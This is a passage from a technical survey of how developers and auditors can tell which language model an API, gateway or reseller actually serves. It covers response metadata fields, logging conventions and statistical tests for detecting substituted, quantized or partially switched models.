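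A log also has to record the model for each call, because one session can involve several models. Bricken and colleagues point out that when an application runs several agents, only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the fallback model, while the others stay on Fable 5.

### What OpenAI's responses contain

OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for its older Chat Completions API, lists ten fields in a complete response, including `model`, which it describes as "the model used for the chat completion". None of the ten fields records earlier attempts or the model name the caller requested, so the caller has to save that name and compare it with `model`.

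OpenAI's response does include the service tier actually used, which may differ from the one the caller requested. Some tiers are cheaper and slower, so the tier used is worth logging for any claim about response times.

The `model` field was enough to reveal the rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The Ask HN post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) includes a log line from `response.completed`, an event that OpenAI's servers send when an answer is finished. Codex users without detailed logging would have had much less evidence of which model had written their code.

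By itself, the slowdown that prompted the subscriber to check the logs would have been poor evidence of a switch. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra check can delay a response that OpenAI then delivers normally. On the same page, OpenAI asks customers who dispute repeated blocks to supply the model, date, time and time zone, and the request ID if they have it. Saving these details for every call also makes it easier to ask the provider about a suspected switch.

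OpenAI warns that the general API's `cyber_policy` error may arrive in the middle of a stream for organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. The pipeline then has part of an answer from the requested model. If a retry rule sends the request to a second model, the pipeline should store the two outputs separately, or discard the first, so that nobody later reads them as one model's answer.

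### The system_fingerprint study

The Chat Completions API has another field, `system_fingerprint`, that looks more promising than `model`. According to OpenAI's reference page, it "represents the backend configuration that the model runs with". OpenAI attaches this string to the response, and despite its name, it is unrelated to the statistical patterns in a model's writing. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a change in the string as a sign that the underlying system has changed.

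Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field was a stable reference to a configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. For each measurement they sent 100 requests to one name. They always used the same US account, stable internet address, prompt and random seed, and a temperature of 0, which minimises randomness in word choice. The fingerprint depends partly on the caller's settings, so with these held constant, any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

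| Requested model | Kind of name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the six names are dated snapshots, and even the steadiest of them produced 37 different fingerprints in two months.

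These figures put a limit on how often two responses can match. If fingerprint *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the responses, the chance that two responses picked at random have the same fingerprint is the sum of all the *p*ᵢ², which can't be larger than the largest *p*ᵢ. For `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` the chance is therefore at most 18.8%, and for `gpt-4.1` it is at most 7.2%. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice and compared today's response with one from last month would see a "change" at least four times out of five. (Responses sent seconds apart may match more often, since these figures pool the whole two months.)

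The study is good evidence that OpenAI's serving set-up varies behind a fixed name, but it doesn't show that the weights changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the fingerprint. If it includes the software version or machine type, one set of weights running on many frequently updated servers would produce many fingerprints. Because the fingerprint's exact contents are unknown, an unchanged fingerprint wouldn't prove that the weights had stayed the same either.

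Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names resolves stably enough to support claims about a model. This seems too strong, because their own definition of instability requires "materially different" configurations, and they report no comparison of the answers that came with different fingerprints. Some of the differences may not have affected the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis do establish that the field is no use as a reference, because a caller can't tell which changes matter.

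The fingerprints still gave some evidence of which snapshot was served. Of the 137 that appeared under the alias `gpt-4o`, 121 also appeared under the August 2024 snapshot, and none appeared under the May or November snapshots. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which listed the August version as the alias's target. Someone with thousands of responses could have used the field to check which snapshot the alias pointed to, but they could have learned little from a single response.

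The match was looser for `gpt-4.1`, which shared 156 of its 223 fingerprints with its dated snapshot. The other 67 never appeared under the snapshot's name. They may have come from the same weights on different servers, but the fingerprints alone don't show whether they did.

Even this limited use is disappearing, because OpenAI now marks `system_fingerprint` as deprecated and its newer Responses API does not return the field.

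### Recording both names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for software records, so that one tool can search the logs of many programs. For each call to a model, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has one field for the requested model, `gen_ai.request.model`, and another for the served model, `gen_ai.response.model`, which should contain the exact name of the model "actually used".

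Two fields are better than a single "model" column, but the format still gives priority to the requested model. Its name must be recorded whenever it is available, while recording the served model is only recommended. Each record's title should also contain the requested model's name, so someone scrolling through a list of calls will see "chat claude-fable-5" even where Opus 4.8 wrote the answer.

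Large systems often keep only a sample of their records, and some choose which to keep as a call starts, before the served model is known. This can cause records of switches to go missing. OpenTelemetry's list of fields that should be ready for that choice includes the requested model but not the served one. If a company sampled this way, keeping every Opus 4.8 record and 1% of its Fable 5 records, it would discard about 99% of the records in which Fable 5 fell back to Opus.

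The field for the served model also holds only one name. If Fable 5 generates the first half of a streamed answer and Opus 4.8 the second, the field has to omit one of them. Keeping the provider's original metadata next to the OpenTelemetry record avoids this loss and doesn't require keeping the prompt or the answer, which may be sensitive.

The requested and served model names can differ even when no switch has occurred. In OpenTelemetry's own examples, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the served model is `gpt-4-0613`, a snapshot that the alias `gpt-4` pointed to. A program that checks for switches therefore needs a list of where each alias was supposed to point on the date of the call.

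The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development" and says existing tools should keep producing the older version unless the user opts in to the new one. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the definitions have since moved to a separate repository, and `gen_ai.provider.name` has replaced the earlier field `gen_ai.system`. Someone who combines logs from several tools may have to search for both fields.

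### Metadata from an intermediary

OpenTelemetry standardises where to record a model's name, but it can't verify that name. If a response has a false name in its `model` field, the logging software will store it.

When a response comes through a gateway or reseller, the provider's encrypted connection ends there, so the intermediary can change the `model` field, the token counts or the `usage.iterations` list before passing the response on. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that switch models partway through a conversation. Its auditor ignores metadata altogether, because a reseller can forge cache statistics and system fingerprints as easily as a model name.

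The caller usually can't check the served model against the provider's logs either. When a gateway uses its own account with the provider, the records of its requests are in that account, which the caller can't see.

A gateway run by an honest operator can also lose information. Many gateways accept requests in OpenAI's format and translate them for other providers. OpenAI's chat format has no standard place for Anthropic's `fallback` block or list of attempts, so a gateway translating a Claude response into that format would have to add its own field or drop those details.

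The metadata's reliability depends on what it shows and who would gain from a lie. If a reseller charges for an expensive model and the `model` field contains the name of a cheap one, the caller should probably believe it, since the reseller had every reason to hide it. The caller learns very little from seeing the expensive model's name, because honest and dishonest resellers would both put it there. A response directly from a developer deserves more trust, as the developer risks its contracts and reputation by misreporting the model. Even then, the caller could not tell from the name whether the developer had served a weakened copy of the right model.

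### Asking the model its name

A caller who doesn't trust the metadata can't identify the model by asking it, because a language model can't look up the name under which a company is serving it. Its answer comes from patterns it learned in training and from the text it is given, including the system prompt.

Tian found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. He was using DeepSeek's official API, so no reseller could have swapped the model. The model probably did this because its training data contained a lot of text in which an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, though Tian did not test this. An auditor who treated the wrong name as proof of substitution would have been mistaken in about two-thirds of these conversations.

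A substituted model can just as easily give the name the customer expects. Tian gave the cheaper models a system prompt like one a reseller might use, and every one of them then answered with the name of the model the customer was supposedly paying for. The customer doesn't see the reseller's system prompt, so the expected name in an answer doesn't show which model produced it.

In 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This can still be true if OpenAI gives the model its correct name. But the model is then only repeating OpenAI's metadata, and a pipeline would do better to read the same name from a metadata field.

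Questions about identity are also easy to recognise, so a dishonest reseller could send "Which model are you?" to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

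## Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A service can easily put a false name in its metadata, but faking the pattern of a model's answers over hundreds of requests is harder. An auditor can therefore use a two-sample test to check whether a service runs the model it names. The auditor collects a reference sample (outputs known to come from the genuine model), sends the same prompts to the service, and measures the distance between the two sets of answers. If the service runs the genuine model, both sets should follow the same pattern.

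The source of the reference sample limits what the test can check. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and generate the sample locally. For a proprietary model, the sample normally has to come from the developer's own API. The test can then show that a reseller's service differs from the developer's, but not whether the developer is serving the model it names.

A service is easiest to test when it sends every request to the same model. Switching is harder to detect when it affects only some requests or happens partway through a conversation.

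### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks a service to pick "heads" or "tails". Language models don't pick evenly, and the size of the bias varies between models. Say the genuine model answers "heads" 90% of the time and a cheaper substitute 60%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging the genuine model and wants an 80% chance of catching the substitute, which statisticians call 80% power. If the auditor already knows the 90% figure, a standard approximation gives the number of queries:

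*n* ≈ [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the genuine model's rate of "heads" and *p*₁ is the substitute's. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% error rate and the 80% power. With rates of 0.9 and 0.6, *n* is 9.1, so about 10 queries are enough. (An exact calculation gives 13, because the number of heads has to be whole.)

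If the service instead runs a compressed copy of the genuine model that answers "heads" 87% of the time, the same formula gives about 670 queries. The gap between the rates is a tenth of what it was, and the number of queries needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If the auditor also has to estimate the genuine model's 90% rate, the test needs about 1,400 answers from the service and another 1,400 from the genuine model.

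In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) evaluated methods for detecting substitution and found that statistical tests on text need many queries and "fail against subtle substitutions". The arithmetic above explains much of this result. A different model usually produces text different enough to detect with few queries, but a compressed copy's text is so close to the original's that an auditor limited to few queries can't distinguish the difference from chance.

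### Comparing whole answers

Most answers are longer than one word, and a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so an auditor can't simply count identical answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar the answers are instead. Their test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

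*P* is the genuine model's distribution of answers and *Q* is the service's. The function *k* scores the similarity of two answers, and E means the average over random pairs. The first term is the average similarity of two genuine answers, the second of two answers from the service, and the third of one answer from each. The result is zero if the service runs the genuine model, because mixed pairs are then as similar as the others, and positive if mixed pairs are less similar.

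Gao and colleagues tried several versions of *k*, and one of the simplest worked best. It is based on the number of positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. Answers to different prompts score zero.

The coin flips give a quick check of the formula. Let *k* be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two answers from the genuine model match 82% of the time, two from the substitute match 52% of the time, and a mixed pair matches 58% of the time. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. For the compressed copy it is 0.0018, a hundred times smaller.

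Two samples from the same model also differ a little by chance, so the auditor needs a threshold. A permutation test provides one:

1. Compute the MMD between the reference sample and the service's answers.
2. Pool all the answers and shuffle them into two new groups, ignoring where each answer came from.
3. Compute the MMD between the new groups, and repeat the shuffle several hundred times.
4. Flag the service if its real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

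If the service runs the genuine model, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, so grouping the answers by their real labels should look like any other grouping. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance how much the model's answers normally vary.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. Their test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It also detected a model fine-tuned on computer code more than half the time, though the prompts were unrelated to code.

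Those simulations compared tokens, but many services return only text, so the auditor has to compare characters, which weakens the test. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the reference, the test caught unrelated models and a 4-bit copy every time. It caught the much larger Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time and an 8-bit copy only 7%. Since the test wrongly flags the genuine model up to 5% of the time, 7% is close to no detection.

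### The 2024 audit of Llama services

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each endpoint being one company's service for one model. The endpoints came from nine companies and covered four Llama models. The researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision in at least half of ten repeated tests. They required a difference at both precisions so that an ordinary 16-bit deployment would pass.

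Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than $1.

The result also depended on the prompts. Amazon's Llama 3 8B passed on Wikipedia passages and programming problems but failed on general instructions. A pass on one kind of prompt may therefore not hold for others, so anyone relying on a service for medical questions should preferably test it on medical questions.

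The audit is more than two years old and the models it tested are obsolete, so it is a poor guide to how these companies behave today. It is still good evidence that well-known companies can serve something measurably different from the published weights.

### Ranking each answer against a local copy

An auditor who has the genuine weights can get more information from each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) describes a test in which the auditor sends each prompt to the service only once, generates 100 answers to the same prompt on their own copy of the model, and checks where the service's answer ranks among them.

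Ranking the answers requires a score for each one. At every step, a model orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely. Zhu and colleagues find each token's rank in the genuine model's ordering, take the logarithm of that rank, and average the logarithms over the answer. A low score means that the answer consists mostly of tokens the genuine model ranked as likely.

The test then computes the percentile *r* of the service's score among the 100 local scores, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, the percentiles should be spread evenly. A compressed copy might produce unlikely tokens slightly too often, which would push the percentiles upwards.

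The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the spread is. It sorts the *n* percentiles from smallest to largest and computes

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest percentile and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where it would fall if the spread were perfectly even. A large ω² leads the auditor to flag the service.

This method needs 100 requests to the service, and they can be ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT, which makes the test hard for a dishonest provider to recognise. But the auditor also has to generate 10,000 answers locally with the genuine weights, which rules out models like Claude and GPT-6.

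The test usually did better than MMD at catching 4-bit copies, but it missed most 8-bit ones. Zhu and colleagues averaged its power over services that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to the compressed copy. For 4-bit copies of three small open-weight models, the average was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it was 4.9%, about the same as the false-alarm rate, and MMD did little better. Running the genuine model on a different type of graphics chip hardly affected the result, so a service that changed only its hardware probably wouldn't trigger many false alarms.

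### Fingerprints from chosen questions

Another approach is to ask questions that different models answer differently. An early example is LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024). *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes it as identifying 42 model versions with excellent accuracy from eight specially written prompts. LLMmap reads only text, so it also works on proprietary models. But its prompts don't look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider could spot them as easily as a question about the model's name.

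Bruckner uses questions that anybody might ask, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". The answers form a statistical pattern, or behavioural fingerprint, that helps identify the model. In his sample of 30 answers, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o's answers varied between 42, 37 and 57.

In July 2026 he collected fingerprints from 165 models through OpenRouter. He used ten tasks, including picking a colour, a city and the result of a coin flip, and gave each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This produced 40 sets of answers per model, with 15 or 30 answers in each. The collection took 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

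To compare two models, Bruckner computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each of the 40 questions and averages the results. The divergence compares each model's distribution of answers with the average of the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's data and 0.46 between two different models.

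With all 40 questions, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With 16 questions and 240 requests, the rate was 9.5%, and an audit of that size costs at most a few cents.

An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for deciding which services to investigate, but too high for accusing one. Suppose an auditor tests 100 services and five of them substitute a different model. The test would flag about 4.6 of those five and 6.9 of the 95 honest services, so most of its flags would be wrong. The test was also less accurate when the reference sample came from a different host, as the sample normally would in practice.

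Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because the hidden reasoning could change the pattern. He also excluded some flagship chat models that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer with no visible reasoning. The published error rates therefore don't cover many of the models an auditor would most like to check.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in October on newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked five multiple-choice questions, three in English and two in Chinese, 50 times each. The reference sample has 1,000 answers per question, but the auditor can reuse it. They turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level.

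For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often the service and the genuine model chose each option. It yields a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both were the same model. Miao and colleagues combine the five *p*-values with a formula called the Cauchy combination test:

*T* = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)]

The tangent becomes very large when *p*ⱼ is close to zero, so one question with a very small *p*-value can outweigh four uninformative ones. If four questions each give a *p*-value of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, *T* is about 64, which corresponds to a combined *p*-value of 0.005. Averaging the five *p*-values would give about 0.4, and the auditor would miss the difference.

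The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of their 16 models with another. For each of the four models whose overall success rates they report, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. Auditing one of these four models cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and a reference sample cost 6 to 96 cents.

Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", which looks too pessimistic when a service replaces a model outright and doesn't try to recognise the test. Their warning is still fair for compressed copies, which Miao and colleagues didn't include among their 16 models.

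### Reading the token probabilities

Some services return log-probabilities with each answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely tokens, and an auditor who has them needs far fewer queries. In the coin example, the auditor needed about 670 answers to tell 90% from 87%, but a single reply with log-probabilities would contain the figure.

In practice the figure fluctuates. Identical requests can produce slightly different log-probabilities, partly because the service processes them alongside other customers' requests and partly because it uses different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this by averaging. They send the single letter "x" ten times to each of two services, or to one service on two dates, and request one token in return. For each token *i* that appears in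 the results, they compute its average log-probability on each side, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. The distance is the average gap over all *m* tokens:

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

A permutation test then sets the threshold, as it does for MMD.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They measured accuracy as the chance that an altered model would produce a larger distance than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. Their method scored 91.5%, and the MMD test of Gao and colleagues scored 67%. Their method could detect a model with about one weight in a thousand removed, while the MMD test could do so only when half the weights were missing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing would cost 14 cents a year with their method and $146 with MMD.

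These results seem to conflict with those of Cai and colleagues, who report that random variation in real services defeats methods based on log-probabilities. This may be partly because averaging removes much of the variation. But the experiments on altered models reproduced only the variation caused by other customers' requests, and a provider's mix of machines could add more. The method also reacts to any lasting change, including a harmless software update, so it is better suited to detecting that a service has changed than to proving that it runs the wrong model.

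The other limitation is access. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone by using what they call border inputs. These are prompts for which two next tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the model's first choice. A model gives each possible token a numerical score. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by *d*, the chance of the first is

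1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. At a low temperature, a small change in *d* can turn a tie into a near-certainty.

Compression that lowers the coin's chance of "heads" from 90% to 87% at a temperature of 1 changes *d* by about 0.3. The same change in *d* on a tied prompt at a temperature of 0.1 would lower the first token's chance from 50% to about 5%. By the earlier formula, an auditor would then need about five queries to notice, instead of 670. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues easily found border inputs for most of the endpoints they tested, and report that their method costs 30 times less than existing ones.

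| Test | Requests to the service | Access the auditor needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 | Text, plus a reference sample | Median power of 77.4% when comparing tokens; 7% for one 8-bit copy when comparing characters |
| Rank-based uniformity (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 | Text, plus the genuine weights | Average power of 39–64% for 4-bit copies; mostly misses 8-bit copies |
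| LLMmap (as Bruckner describes it) | 8 | Text | Identifies 42 model versions |
| One-word fingerprints (Bruckner) | 240 | Text, plus a reference sample | Equal error rate of 9.5% |
| Multiple-choice fingerprints (Miao and colleagues) | 250 | Text, plus a reference sample | Over 99.5% correct for four models |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | 10 | Log-probabilities, plus a reference sample | Ranks altered models above unaltered ones 91.5% of the time |

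The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different measures and tasks. For example, telling GPT-6 Sol from Claude is much easier than telling a model from its 8-bit copy.

### GateScope's measurements of ten gateways

Lin and colleagues built GateScope, a tool for auditing commercial gateways. It asks 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, geography, and events from 2021 to 2025. The model has to list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. GateScope then measures features such as whether the answer is right, the number and length of the steps, and whether the model used mathematical notation.

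The researchers trained a separate classifier to recognise each of 24 models from answers collected through the developers' own APIs. On test data from the same source, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.968, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. The classifiers also rejected all five models that were not in their training data.

The team then collected 275 answers for each model on each of the ten gateways, which it doesn't name. Nine of them offered GPT-5. On three of the nine, the classifier recognised fewer than half of the answers as GPT-5's, compared with 97% on OpenAI's own API. The lowest of the three scored 13% for GPT-5 and only 47% for GPT-4o. Another scored 35% for GPT-5 but 86% for GPT-4o, so a gateway that seems faithful for one model may not be for another. Some did well throughout, including one that scored about 95% or more on all three models it offered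 in the main comparison.

These percentages don't measure the share of requests that a gateway switched to another model. If a gateway added its own instructions to every prompt, the genuine model might answer in a different style and the classifier might not recognise it. A score of 13% is hard to explain without substitution or some other major change, but a score of 80% could have many causes.

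GateScope also runs a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes it, and later asks the model to recall it. GPT-4o on OpenAI's API passed the last two memory checks in all five trials. On one gateway, requests for GPT-4o passed one of these checks in one trial and the other in two. Lin and colleagues suggest that this gateway may have used a weaker model or silently removed earlier parts of the conversation.

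For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied. One charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much. Response times varied far more on some gateways than on OpenAI's API, but the researchers rightly treat this only as supporting evidence, because a busy server or slow network could have the same effect. They also count changes in `system_fingerprint` as a sign of switching, but this is weak evidence because the field often changes on OpenAI's own API under a fixed model name.

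### Finding the cause of a difference

A statistical test can show that two sets of answers differ, but not why. Miao and colleagues demonstrated this by changing only a model's settings. After moderate changes, such as added instructions about style or format, their test flagged the genuine DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. After larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, the test flagged the genuine GPT-6 Sol every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to small changes, but with some of them the test still wrongly flagged it in up to 31% of audits.

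A single missing space can make a test flag a service. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on a service run by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged the service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19%. They found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. This badly disrupts a test that compares answers position by position, as the MMD test does. Once they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

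Perplexity's failures in the 2024 audit could also have come from running the right weights at a lower temperature. By the MMD measure, its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Gao and colleagues noticed that its answers were unusually repetitive, which a lower temperature could explain. The three answers they print for one prompt, about a book of interviews, all give the same publisher and year.

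An auditor can judge how plausible substitution is by testing specific explanations for a difference between the service's answers and a reference sample. If the difference disappears when the reference sample uses a lower temperature, the service is probably running the right model at the wrong temperature. Miao and colleagues test for substitution by calculating which of 15 candidate models best explains the answers. In simulations, 25 answers were enough to pick the right model 98% of the time. However, the calculation always picks a candidate, even when the real substitute isn't on the list, so the auditor also needs to check that the best match explains the answers well.

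A close fingerprint match doesn't establish how two models came to resemble each other. Bruckner found that the answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. He presents this as a fact about the answers and makes no claim about intent.

A passing result also needs careful interpretation. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its Llama endpoints passed the 2024 audit. Either those endpoints ran unquantized weights, or the quantization was too mild for the test to detect.

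## When only some requests or turns are switched

When a fallback, an outage or a dishonest reseller causes a switch, it may affect only a fraction of requests. Researchers call this dilution. Suppose a service sends a fraction *q* of its requests, chosen at random, to a substitute. The chance that *n* replies include at least one from the substitute is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 5% of requests are switched (*q* = 5%), a sample of 20 replies has a 64% chance of including at least one from the substitute model, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. These are the highest detection rates a test can achieve with that many replies, since an auditor can't find a substitute's reply in a sample that doesn't contain one. Actual tests do worse because none can identify individual replies with perfect accuracy.

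### Why small fractions need so many requests

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call a reply a "tell" if it is atypical of the genuine model. Suppose that 50% of the substitute's replies and 5% of the genuine model's replies are tells. A service that never switches models would then produce at least one tell in 60 replies about 95% of the time, so a single tell is no evidence of switching. The auditor has to check whether the tell rate is above 5%. With 5% dilution, it rises only to 7.25%, and detecting that rise takes about 660 replies by the formula used earlier for coin flips. At 2.5% dilution it takes about 2,500, so halving the fraction of switched replies roughly quadruples the number of replies needed.

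Detecting dilution takes far fewer replies if the genuine model almost never produces a tell, because one tell is then enough to flag the service. In the same example, a test of 65 replies would detect 5% dilution 80% of the time, and halving the diluted fraction would only double the number of replies needed. But to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, no more than about one in 1,300 genuine replies could contain a tell.

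Both calculations assume that every request has the same independent chance of being switched. But 60 harmless test questions would never trigger a fallback that reacts to dangerous content, and 60 requests sent within one minute will probably all miss an outage or all fall inside it. An auditor should therefore spread the test over time and use the kinds of prompts the pipeline really sends. A dishonest service may also treat requests differently if it recognises them as a test. Miao and colleagues point out that the fraction of requests switched in the audit can then differ from the fraction in ordinary traffic.

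### Planning an audit with IRIS

IRIS, a method by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, prompts a model for something random, such as a digit or a short string of digits. Before the audit, the auditor collects answers from the genuine model and from a library of possible substitutes. A classifier learns to distinguish the models using 179 features of their answers, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. A reply counts as a sign of substitution if the classifier gives the genuine model too low a probability.

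The auditor then measures how often the genuine model and each possible substitute produce tells, and chooses the smallest fraction of switching worth detecting. These figures determine how many requests the audit needs. Fixing that number before contacting the service prevents the auditor from sending requests until a suspicious result turns up, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

The tell rate also gives an estimate of the switched fraction. If *h* is the genuine model's tell rate and *s* is the substitute's, the service's tell rate *f* should be

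*f* = (1 − *q*)*h* + *qs*

which rearranges to

*q* = (*f* − *h*) / (*s* − *h*)

With *h* = 5%, *s* = 50% and an observed rate of 14%, the estimate is 20%. If the substitute isn't in the library, *s* is unknown. Setting it to 100%, the highest possible value, gives a lower bound of 9.5% in this example.

To test IRIS, the researchers mixed real answers from 17 models accessed through OpenRouter. When a substitute model answered 30% of 80 requests, IRIS detected the switching in 85% of services on average, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. Its estimates of the switched fraction were typically within four percentage points of the true value. Detection fell only to 78% when the substitute was missing from IRIS's library.

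Those averages cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 because their answers were too hard to tell apart, often when the models were closely related. The averages may therefore leave out cases where a reseller replaces a model with a cheaper one from the same family. IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts running the same open-weight model, apparently because the hosts differed in compression and serving software.

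An independent test by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, found many more false alarms. IRIS flagged four of 16 models when each was compared with itself. The sample is small, and they were comparing IRIS with their own method. Part of the gap may be because they assumed that 5% of honest replies would be tells, whereas Zhang, Zhang and Qin measured the rate on fresh replies from the genuine model. Anyone using IRIS should probably measure that rate again shortly before each audit.

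### Odd replies and odd settings

Honest hosts also differ in temperature, repetition penalties and default instructions, and a test that tolerates these differences may miss dilution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish changes in settings from dilution in *API-TAIL*. A change in settings tends to shift all the replies together, whereas dilution adds a few individually odd replies.

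Like the rank-based test, their method needs the genuine model's weights. It has three steps:

1. Score each reply by how surprising the genuine model finds its words. The score *z* is the reply's total surprise minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation.
2. Find the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch average roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that the host's settings cause.
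3. Count the replies whose *z* is still above 3.

To set a limit on odd replies, the auditor runs the same procedure on local replies under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. For each setting, the auditor finds the number of odd replies that batches of these replies exceed only 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these numbers as the limit.

For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 odd replies out of 200, so the test flags the service only if at least 8 stand out. With 10% dilution, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. An unrelated model easily produces 8 odd replies, but an older version of the same model often doesn't, because the newer version could plausibly have written many of its replies.

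With 200 requests and 10% dilution, API-TAIL essentially always detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when it was served in place of Qwen3.8-27B. It detected the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with long ones. Doubling the number of requests raised these rates to 62% and 93%.

More worryingly, when the long answers came from Qwen3.6-27B on its developer's own platform rather than another host, the test caught at most 7% of diluted services, even with 400 requests and 25% dilution. Both hosts nominally ran the same model, so the difference presumably comes from how they ran it. A test that reliably detects a substitute model on one host may therefore miss it on another.

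API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. The tests of Gao and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues, adjusted to tolerate the same range of settings, never detected the 10% dilution in the main comparison. But API-TAIL can't tolerate every change. One host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged that host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics chip.

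### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

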